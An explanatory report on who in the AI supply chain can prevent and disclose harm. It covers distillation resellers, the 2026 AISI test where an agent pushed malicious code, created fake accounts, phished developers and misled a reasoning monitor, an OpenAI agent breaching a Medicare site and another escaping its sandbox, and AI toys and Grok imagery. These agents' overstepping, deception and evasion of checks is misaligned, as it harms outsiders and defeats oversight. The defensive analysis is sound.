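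Amazon has some advantages as a reviewer. It knows what other business the customer does with it, may already have vetted the customer, and can suspend the whole account. But Anthropic knows more about how people misuse Claude. If a group sends half its requests to Anthropic and half through Bedrock, neither company has the full record. Anthropic reported in February that networks of fake accounts were already spreading their traffic across its service and other companies' clouds.

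### Pooled users and divided work

Resellers add another layer between the user and the developer. The advisory describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which buy access to American models and resell it to customers in China. Other intermediaries, called aggregators, offer many developers' models through one service and automatically hide information about the user.

Anthropic found one reseller that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a reviewer who opened one account might find a student's essay alongside a prompt designed to collect training data. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

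Legitimate applications also pool users. The phone company's chatbot may send thousands of people's questions through a single account, and if one of those people is a criminal, banning the account would cut off everyone. The model developer has to ask the application developer to find and block that person.

A careful attacker can also divide the work among several developers' models. Suppose a campaign would produce 16 flags and each developer reviews accounts with at least five. If the attacker splits the work evenly among four developers, each will see four flags and none will investigate. Anthropic acknowledged in its espionage report that it could see only what the hackers did with Claude. According to the September advisory, Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one.

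Developers can counter this only by sharing information. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and it told industry partners about the espionage campaign. The agencies want model developers, cloud providers and aggregators to routinely match suspicious activity across companies. An indicator such as a network address or a payment detail can link accounts at two companies without either sharing its customers' conversations, so even Amazon could contribute under its current terms for Bedrock.

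But these companies compete for the same customers, and a list of accounts reveals who those customers are. They also cannot monitor an attacker's most suspicious tasks once the attacker moves them to an open-weight model on a private computer.

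## AI agents that harmed outsiders: the UK AISI test and the Medicare breach

The hackers who used Claude for espionage intended the harm, and Anthropic's task was to recognise them. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, without being asked to, AI systems attacked outsiders who had no role in building or running them. During a British government test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. An OpenAI model that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website.

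### What an agent adds

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes AI agents as models connected to tools and designed to act on their own over many steps. The model itself only produces text. When it writes a command, a separate program runs it and returns the result, and the model then generates its next step. This can go on for hours without a person reading any of it.

Whoever runs that program is the agent's operator. The operator may be an application developer, a customer, a testing laboratory or the model developer itself. The operator can log every command, choose the agent's tools and decide which parts of the internet the agent can reach. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which has no effect until someone follows it, an agent's command takes effect as soon as the program runs it. The operator is therefore often the last party, other than the victim, that can prevent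 the harm.

### The test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a secret piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with general-release models such as Fable 5 were off.

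On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had run the challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or about one in five of the 43 it attempted.

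In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the code of a small GitHub project. It then created several fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into following its instructions. The Record adds that the agent sent phishing emails to real developers.

The maintainer refused the change. *糟糕，ChatGPT和Claude“攻击”真人了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that another GitHub user had tested the code, found it was malicious and posted a warning. It also reports that a configuration error had marked the challenge's normal entrance as out of scope, so the agent looked elsewhere. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

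AISI has acknowledged that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the disabled classifiers. These conditions explain how an agent could reach a stranger's project, but no agent attacked anyone in 112 of the 122 runs, and the choice of model evidently mattered too.

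### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it had simply mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the run in a simulator with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

A model can take in only so much text, so on a long task an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from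 none to 16, for a total of 225 per model. They also asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section that stated "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%, but even 3% is alarming for such a plain instruction. An operator would normally put the instruction in the original prompt, where it might work better.

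Five other models often attacked after similar clarifications, even though, when asked, they said this would harm real people. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. An operator can't rely on asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable, because the agent may give the right answer and carry out the plan anyway.

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers' projects contain one too. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the year was in fact 2026. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never direct it at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers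 found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

### Did newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. As in the original test, the classifiers were off.

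| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of the runs checked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Said its tools' results were fake in 89% of runs |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Ran out of room for text in 153 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Said its tools' results were fake in 24% of runs |
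| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Same as Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Same as Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Mainly cited practical obstacles when it held back |

The newer Claude models look much safer, but they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The result for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may go ahead when the attack is easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release, attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

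Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found severe overreach. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models' results are due to better training or awareness of the test, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026).

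Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. In an earlier assessment of four similar incidents in its own testing, it found that adding alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But in Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figures for the same two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Both sets of results point to an improvement, but the large gap between them suggests that the percentages depend heavily on how the test is built and are a poor guide to how often an agent would attack in real use.

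### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

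OpenAI later told the agency that its model had used the public reporting interface to make the server carry out its instructions, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

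| Australian date | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
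| 24 September | Albanese made it public | 97 |

(Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still 18 June in California.)

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company may not have known about it for most of the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because its security team had recorded the incident by then.

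The company then emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability" and offering a briefing. OpenAI's model had used the flaw to read files on a government server, which made the matter more serious than a flaw an outside researcher might report to that address. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox, and the news took another week to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

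### Who could have stopped them

Four controls could have prevented each incident, and three of them belonged to the people who built or ran the agent.

| Control | AISI test | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | In place, but Mythos 5 attacked anyway | Did not prevent the intrusion |
| Developer's classifiers | Off, by AISI's choice | OpenAI ran the agent without its usual public safeguards |
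| Operator's network limits | Internet open, by AISI's choice | OpenAI let the agent reach government sites |
| Victim's own security | The maintainer refused the code | The site had a flaw that needed no password |

AISI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since it wanted to know what the models could do and the classifiers would have hidden this by blocking dangerous steps. But turning them off also removed a protection for outsiders, which AISI needed to replace.

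The customers Anthropic has vetted to use its Mythos models are in a similar position. Mythos 5 ships without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so these customers rely more heavily on the model's training and their own network limits.

Classifiers would probably have helped. Anthropic studied three of the similar incidents from its own testing in depth and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. Anthropic's live monitors also caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. This is a reason to check an agent's actions as well as its explanation of them.

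The two victims had very different defences. Services Australia has a 24-hour cybersecurity centre, and it was responsible for a flaw that a human hacker could also have used. The GitHub maintainer was protected by a stranger who chose to test the code. It would be unreasonable to rely mainly on such people to guard against badly supervised agents.

### Limits on the network

The simplest network limit is to disconnect the agent from the internet. This should do little to limit a simulated exercise, since the operator can supply the target and any websites or software the agent needs. AISI (2026) now says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

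The operator also has to check that the limit works. In Anthropic's four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. Trying to open an outside website before each exercise would probably have exposed the mistake.

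Isolation can also fail because the agent breaks out. According to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face infrastructure. Network limits on an agent skilled at hacking therefore have to withstand attacks by the agent itself.

Most useful agents need some internet access, but an operator could let a programming agent download code from GitHub without letting it create accounts or post anything. This restriction would have blocked both the malicious submission and the fake accounts in the AISI test. AISI is building similar, finer network controls, along with live monitoring.

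A list of permitted websites would have protected Medicare much less. An agent researching medical spending has an obvious reason to visit a Medicare statistics site, so the operator would probably have put the site on the list. The attack used the same public interface as honest visitors. To stop it, OpenAI would have had to inspect the agent's requests and recognise that one of them was an attack, which again requires a classifier or a live monitor.

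### Telling someone outside the chain

Contracts between a cloud provider, a model developer and an application developer can require each to warn the others of a security problem, but they don't normally require anyone to warn outsiders such as the maintainer and Services Australia. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held personal information to notify the people affected, but here that organisation was the victim and, as far as anyone knows, the agent took no personal information. Sparke Helmore examines how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply to such intrusions. It is far from clear that existing law gave OpenAI a deadline for telling Services Australia. Even if a victim has the right to sue, it can't do so until it learns of the intrusion.

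The operator is usually best placed to give notice because it has the logs of what the agent did and to whom. The operator was OpenAI in the Medicare case and AISI in the British case. AISI and Anthropic had to agree terms before a small number of Anthropic's researchers could study the full transcripts with their AISI counterparts. A rule that made only model developers responsible for notice could therefore miss incidents that the developer can't see.

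With a commercial agent, the facts may be spread across several firms. Suppose the phone company's chatbot becomes an agent that can browse the web and breaks into a stranger's server. The stranger may see only an internet address that belongs to a cloud provider. The cloud provider can find out which customer was using the address, and the application developer has the record of commands. The model developer may have the text that led to those commands. A sensible rule would require the operator to notify the victim, require the model developer to do so if it discovers the attack first, and require the cloud provider to pass on complaints.

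Such a rule would still depend on firms looking for their own agents' misconduct, which is a large job. Since its incident, AISI has scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. It then searched about 481 million, and an initial filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

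A legal deadline for notice would also need a starting point. If a three-day deadline had started with the Medicare breach, OpenAI would probably have missed it before knowing that anything had happened. If the deadline starts when the operator discovers the attack, it never starts for an operator that never reads its logs. The rule would therefore also have to require operators to review their agents' logs regularly.

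## Application filtering: an AI toy and Grok's image tool

Most application developers run products such as chatbots, toys or photo editors, which are much less dangerous than a hacking agent. Any harm comes from what a person reads, hears or sees, and it often depends on facts that only the application developer can collect. In 2025 a talking teddy bear failed because its maker did too little with those facts. An image tool on the social network X failed a few weeks later, although one company controlled the model, the application and the website.

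### What the application developer knows

"Where can I find matches?" is an ordinary question from an adult during a power cut but alarming from a five-year-old alone in a bedroom, and the model receives the same words in both cases. The toymaker knows that its product is a teddy bear that parents buy for play, and it can ask them the child's age. It can also rule out whole subjects that a general-purpose assistant has to handle.

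This makes filtering easier. When a toy's filter raises a false alarm, the toy just changes the subject, whereas a false alarm from one of Anthropic's classifiers may lose a biologist an afternoon's work. A toymaker can therefore use a filter that blocks many harmless replies.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, examined the controls on three AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The toys were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and a stuffed rocket from a company called Curio. (The rocket's name is Grok, but it has nothing to do with the AI model Grok discussed below.)

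| Control | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Curio's app lets parents add their own | They can lose their effect in a long conversation |
| Topic limits | Miko's app lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases | A child can use a different word |
| Filters | Miko appears to use Google's Gemini models for some of its safeguards | They rely on a correct transcript of what the child said |
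| Limits on memory | Miko 3 treats most prompts as the start of a new conversation | The toy is less engaging |
| Age setting | Parents can enter an age for the rocket and the robot, but not for Kumma | The toy may not know which child is talking |
| Human review | Curio gives parents full transcripts | Parents read them afterwards, if at all |

Some of these controls failed for ordinary reasons. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviated title of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game even when the user's age was set to five. Parents who paid for a subscription could set a daily time limit, but the limit did not apply to the robot itself. None of the toys automatically alerted parents when a worrying subject came up.

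A toy could check ages better by recognizing each child's voice or face, but the company would then have to collect biometric data. Miko 3 already has facial recognition, and the company's privacy policy allows it to store such data for up to three years. Many parents would probably prefer a stricter filter for everyone.

### An hour with a teddy bear

Murray and colleagues bought four toys for a total of $494. One, a plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test. They asked the other three about sex, drugs and violence, and where to find dangerous objects. They asked these questions both at the start of a conversation and during longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The testers were adults, but they consulted child development specialists about the method.

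The long conversations mattered because safeguards often weaken as a conversation continues. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. Even without this effect, a short test would often miss problems that a long one would catch. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being unsuitable, the chance of at least one unsuitable reply would be about 5% in a conversation of ten replies and about 63% in one of 200.

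Curio's rocket and Miko 3 deflected most of the questions, though Miko 3 said where to look for matches. Kumma did much worse. With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations, it usually gave a little information about mature subjects and then tried to change the subject. In longer ones, it discussed sexual practices in detail and raised sexual themes that the researchers had not mentioned.

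Kumma's owners could also choose a different model on FoloToy's website. When the researchers switched to one from the French developer Mistral, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, along with a warning never to play with matches alone. OpenAI could not have blocked that answer because it had no part in producing it. Only FoloToy could have applied a filter to every model it offered.

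The researchers raised the subject of sex themselves and sometimes kept pressing it, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so a parent can't learn from the test how often Kumma would give inappropriate answers. But a young child could easily ask where the matches are, and the researchers got an answer to that question without pressing.

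### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models directly, but it lets other companies build children's products on them. Its policies require those companies to keep minors safe. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but they could not determine whether toymakers had to use the tools.

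PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Within days OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). OpenAI controlled the model behind the bear's GPT-4o replies, so the suspension could affect bears already sold, which a shop could not do. But the suspension could not stop FoloToy from using another developer's model.

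OpenAI had been able to read Kumma's replies all along. But a discussion of sex between adults doesn't break a rule about minors, and the text may not reveal that the listener is a child. OpenAI acted only after a consumer group bought the bear, talked to it and published the results.

It could have learned this much earlier. FoloToy's product page advertised a teddy bear "powered by GPT-4o", and anyone could order one for $99. A toymaker has to advertise its product, unlike the hackers in the espionage case, who hid their purpose from Anthropic. A model developer could therefore search for toys that use its models and test a few.

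A model provider could also ask new customers what they are building. PIRG tested whether providers do this in 2026 by signing up for developer accounts. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to the technology site Futurism. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* names the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop PIRG from building the chatbot there.

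Such a question would be more useful if the answer changed how the developer treated the account. The developer could apply stricter classifiers to every request from a declared children's product, or ask to see the toymaker's tests first. A dishonest toymaker could still lie, but the developer would have a clear reason to close the account when the toy appeared in a shop.

FoloToy took its toys off sale, announced a safety audit of all its products and resumed sales about a week later. Soon afterwards, Futurism found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options on Kumma's website. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered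 toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy apparently fixed the worst problems in a few weeks, which suggests it could have fixed them before selling the toy.

### Shops and bans

The publicity led to improvements in one bear, but in PIRG's 2026 tests, toys from other companies gave answers similar to the bear's earlier ones, including detailed sexual descriptions from a rabbit and a panda. A plush cat marketed to children as young as three described massacres to NBC News reporters, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*. After NBC told retailers about its findings, Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's removed the cat from sale. Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the toys it removed, so it too had relied on outsiders to find the problem.

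By early December 2026 Amazon had removed most children's AI chatbot toys from its website. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that more than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to do so, and that eBay had not yet followed. Amazon says brands now need its approval to sell such toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that the advocacy group Fairplay found a few toys Amazon had missed and wants the company to explain how it will approve others.

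A shop can't monitor what a toy says after the sale, but it can refuse to stock a toy without test results. That is a strong incentive for a small company that depends on Amazon for its customers, but a weaker one for a company like FoloToy, which sells from its own website.

Two states have gone further. On 24 November New York banned the manufacture and sale of AI chatbot toys for five years. The ban takes effect in February 2027, with fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. California had already passed a four-year ban, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. California's ban covers sales to children under 16, according to *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026); an earlier version of the bill set the limit at under 18.

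These bans are much easier to enforce than a rule about what toys may say, because an inspector or a shop can find out whether a toy contains a chatbot without testing its conversation at length. But the bans also remove toys that behave well and toys that might help children learn a language. They also depend on what counts as a toy for children. Amazon still sells AI companions marketed to adults, and Kumma's product page gave no age range.

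Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, argued against the California bill before it passed. Researchers know very little about how children use AI toys, and Hinduja thinks they would know no more when a ban ended. He cites Kumma as evidence that public scrutiny works, because FoloToy withdrew and audited the bear after PIRG exposed it. The loss to research is a fair objection, but such scrutiny starts only after a toy is on sale, and the 2026 results suggest that other toymakers learned little from FoloToy's case.

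### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is an AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on X, where users can ask it questions or send it a picture to change, and it posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. Users asked Grok to alter photographs of women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or show them in sexual positions.

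Interest in Grok's image tool grew rapidly after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) count more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, each estimated how many were sexual.

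| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | One AI model found images of women, another judged whether they were sexual; people checked a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| Share judged sexual | At least 41%, counting women only | 65%, counting men, women and children |
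| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

The CCDH total comes from multiplying the share in the sample by the number of images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of 20,000, so

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The same method gives an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children on X, based on 101 in the sample. This estimate is less precise because it rests on so few images. Even if CCDH labelled every image correctly, sampling error could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

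The 3 million figure depends much more on CCDH's definition than on sampling error. CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, which would include a user who put themselves in a swimsuit as a joke. Neither study established how many of the people were real or had agreed to the change. CCDH also had a history of conflict with Musk, who had sued it over earlier research on X in a case that a court dismissed. But Conger and colleagues found that both sets of data indicated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, so the scale is not seriously in doubt. Neither total includes images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

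### Three routes to the same tool

X tightened its rules twice in January.

| Date | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could create images through Grok on X | Paying users could continue, and some non-subscribers could still edit pictures |
| 14 January | Nobody could ask Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X; sexual images in Grok's app and on its website |

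Limiting the tool to paying users in January greatly reduced the number of images, though The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without subscriptions could still use it to undress others. A subscription links a request to a payment card, which may discourage some users and help the police, but it doesn't show whether the person in the photograph has agreed.

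No layer of the supply chain can observe that agreement directly. X's second restriction avoided the problem by banning revealing images of all real people, even those who had consented. A chatbot's developer does much the same by blocking sexual content for every user.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis. But when they published on 22 January, the ban did not cover Grok's own app or website. A company that offers the same model in three places has to install its filter in each one or put it in front of the model.

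### One owner

The toymaker and OpenAI each held part of the information about Kumma, but xAI made Grok and owned X, so it had the photograph, the request, the new image and the public post. It could change the model, filter the application, delete the post and suspend the user, so the accountability horizon can't explain why it failed to act sooner.

The task was also feasible with the available technology. The New York Times, working from outside the company, used two AI models to sort half a million of the images, and xAI could have run a similar check before Grok posted anything. A filter could check the request for phrases such as "remove her clothes", the uploaded photograph for a real person, and the finished picture for nudity or underwear. Users would have found ways around some of these checks, but many of the January requests were obvious.

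Human review would have been expensive but feasible. Grok posted about 490,000 images a day at the height of the episode. If each image took five seconds to review, checking them all would have taken about 680 hours a day, or 85 people working eight-hour shifts. If classifiers had approved the obviously harmless images, far fewer people could have reviewed the rest.

More likely, the company did not make prevention a priority. It released an editing tool that would undress strangers, its owner publicised the tool with a picture of himself in a bikini, and the main restrictions came only after an international outcry. X and xAI did not reply to Conger and colleagues, so the company's account of its decision is missing. But on 6 January X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history.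 A company that profits from attention may have less reason to stop such a trend quickly than an independent supplier worried about its reputation.

Common ownership of Grok and X also made the harm worse, because a user could create an image and publish it to X's audience with one public request. Someone who uses a separate "nudifying" program has to find it, make the image and then publish it elsewhere. An independent model developer might at least have threatened to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with FoloToy.

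### Governments and app stores

The chain included no independent firm, so pressure had to come from outside it. By 22 January the governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating whether the images broke their laws. Indonesia and Malaysia also announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). A national block can cover both the app and the website, but it also stops harmless uses, and people can get around it with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

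App stores are another point of control, because Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can easily install. They can reject an update, raise an app's age rating, remove the app, or make a safety feature a condition of staying in the store. Their reviewers can try an image tool before approving it. They don't see the pictures users make after that, so they then depend largely on complaints and news reports, much as Macy's did with the toys.

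Removing Grok's app would have closed only one of the three routes. People could still have opened Grok's website in a browser or sent their request to its account on X. To block access through X, a store would also have had to remove X's app, which would have punished millions of people who had never used Grok to alter a photograph. Even then, copies already installed would usually have kept working, and people could still have used X's website.

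The threat of removal is therefore probably more useful than removal. An app store can set a deadline for the developer to stop the tool from undressing real people, then repeat a reviewer's test. It doesn't need to design a filter or inspect private messages. But the threat also gives two companies a great deal of power over what everyone else may publish, and it could work just as well against a newspaper or messaging app that a government dislikes.

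### Testing the model and testing the product

A model developer's safety tests alone would not have predicted either failure. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testers concentrate too much on models in isolation. System prompts, filters, stored preferences, search tools and databases may sit between the model and the user, and different firms control them. Each can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another. Neumann and Singh call the combined process a "cascade".

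They illustrate it with an imagined company's support chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's classifier labels these messages a mental-health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee, who was having a stressful afternoon, ends up with a formal report on file. A test of the model alone would find nothing wrong, because its reply fitted the information it received.

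The toys provide some evidence for the argument. Kumma, the bear, used GPT-4o. Curio's rocket probably used an OpenAI model too, because Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. Yet the rocket kept to its limits in long conversations and Kumma did not. The comparison is imperfect because Curio doesn't say which model it uses. But Miko 3's short memory and trouble with its own name are clearly features of the product, and no test of a language model would reveal them.

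Changing only the model can also change how a product behaves, as the match-lighting instructions from Mistral's model showed. A toy with five models, three age settings and two languages has 30 versions to test, and following PIRG's advice to parents would mean testing each for at least an hour. FoloToy could have reduced the work by offering one model, but it would still have had to repeat the tests when OpenAI replaced that model with a newer one.

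Testing the finished product reveals what went wrong but not which component caused it, a weakness Neumann and Singh also describe. PIRG could tell parents not to buy Kumma, but it could not tell whether FoloToy's instructions were poor, its filter was missing, or GPT-4o had failed despite good instructions and a filter. Neumann and Singh therefore want testers to examine the components and their interactions as well, and to keep testing models separately. Their paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how many failures the extra testing would catch. That testing would also require access that no single firm now has.

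The result of a product test also depends on what the testers look for. Miko 3 did fairly well on PIRG's questions about dangerous and mature subjects. Two months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested it and two other toys, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". The group, which reviews media and technology for families, gave more weight to emotional attachment and the collection of children's data. A toy that refuses every question about knives can still plead with a child not to leave, as Miko 3 sometimes did in PIRG's test.

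A realistic test of Grok would have had to include X itself. A laboratory test could have shown that the model was able to put a photographed person in a bikini, but not that thousands of strangers would ask it to, or that the pictures would appear in public under the victims' own posts. xAI could have discovered the basic problem before launch by having one employee post a photograph of themselves and another ask Grok to undress the person in it.

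## How the law divides duties: the EU AI Act and liability

A law can require the kind of testing that would have caught the teddy bear's answers, but it has to specify which firm must do the testing. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties to firms in the chain before anything goes wrong, while liability law determines who pays afterwards.

### Three roles

The Act gives most of its duties to three kinds of firm. The provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can do many different tasks and puts it on the EU market. The provider of an AI system builds a product, or has one built, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act also covers firms outside Europe if they sell there or if people in the EU use their system's output. The Act has no separate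 role for chip makers or for cloud providers that only rent out machines.

In the phone company's case, the model developer is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider and the phone company is the deployer. But if the phone company commissions the chatbot and offers it under its own name, it may count as the system provider.

Most of the AI Act's duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts.

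| Role | Main duties | What it must pass on |
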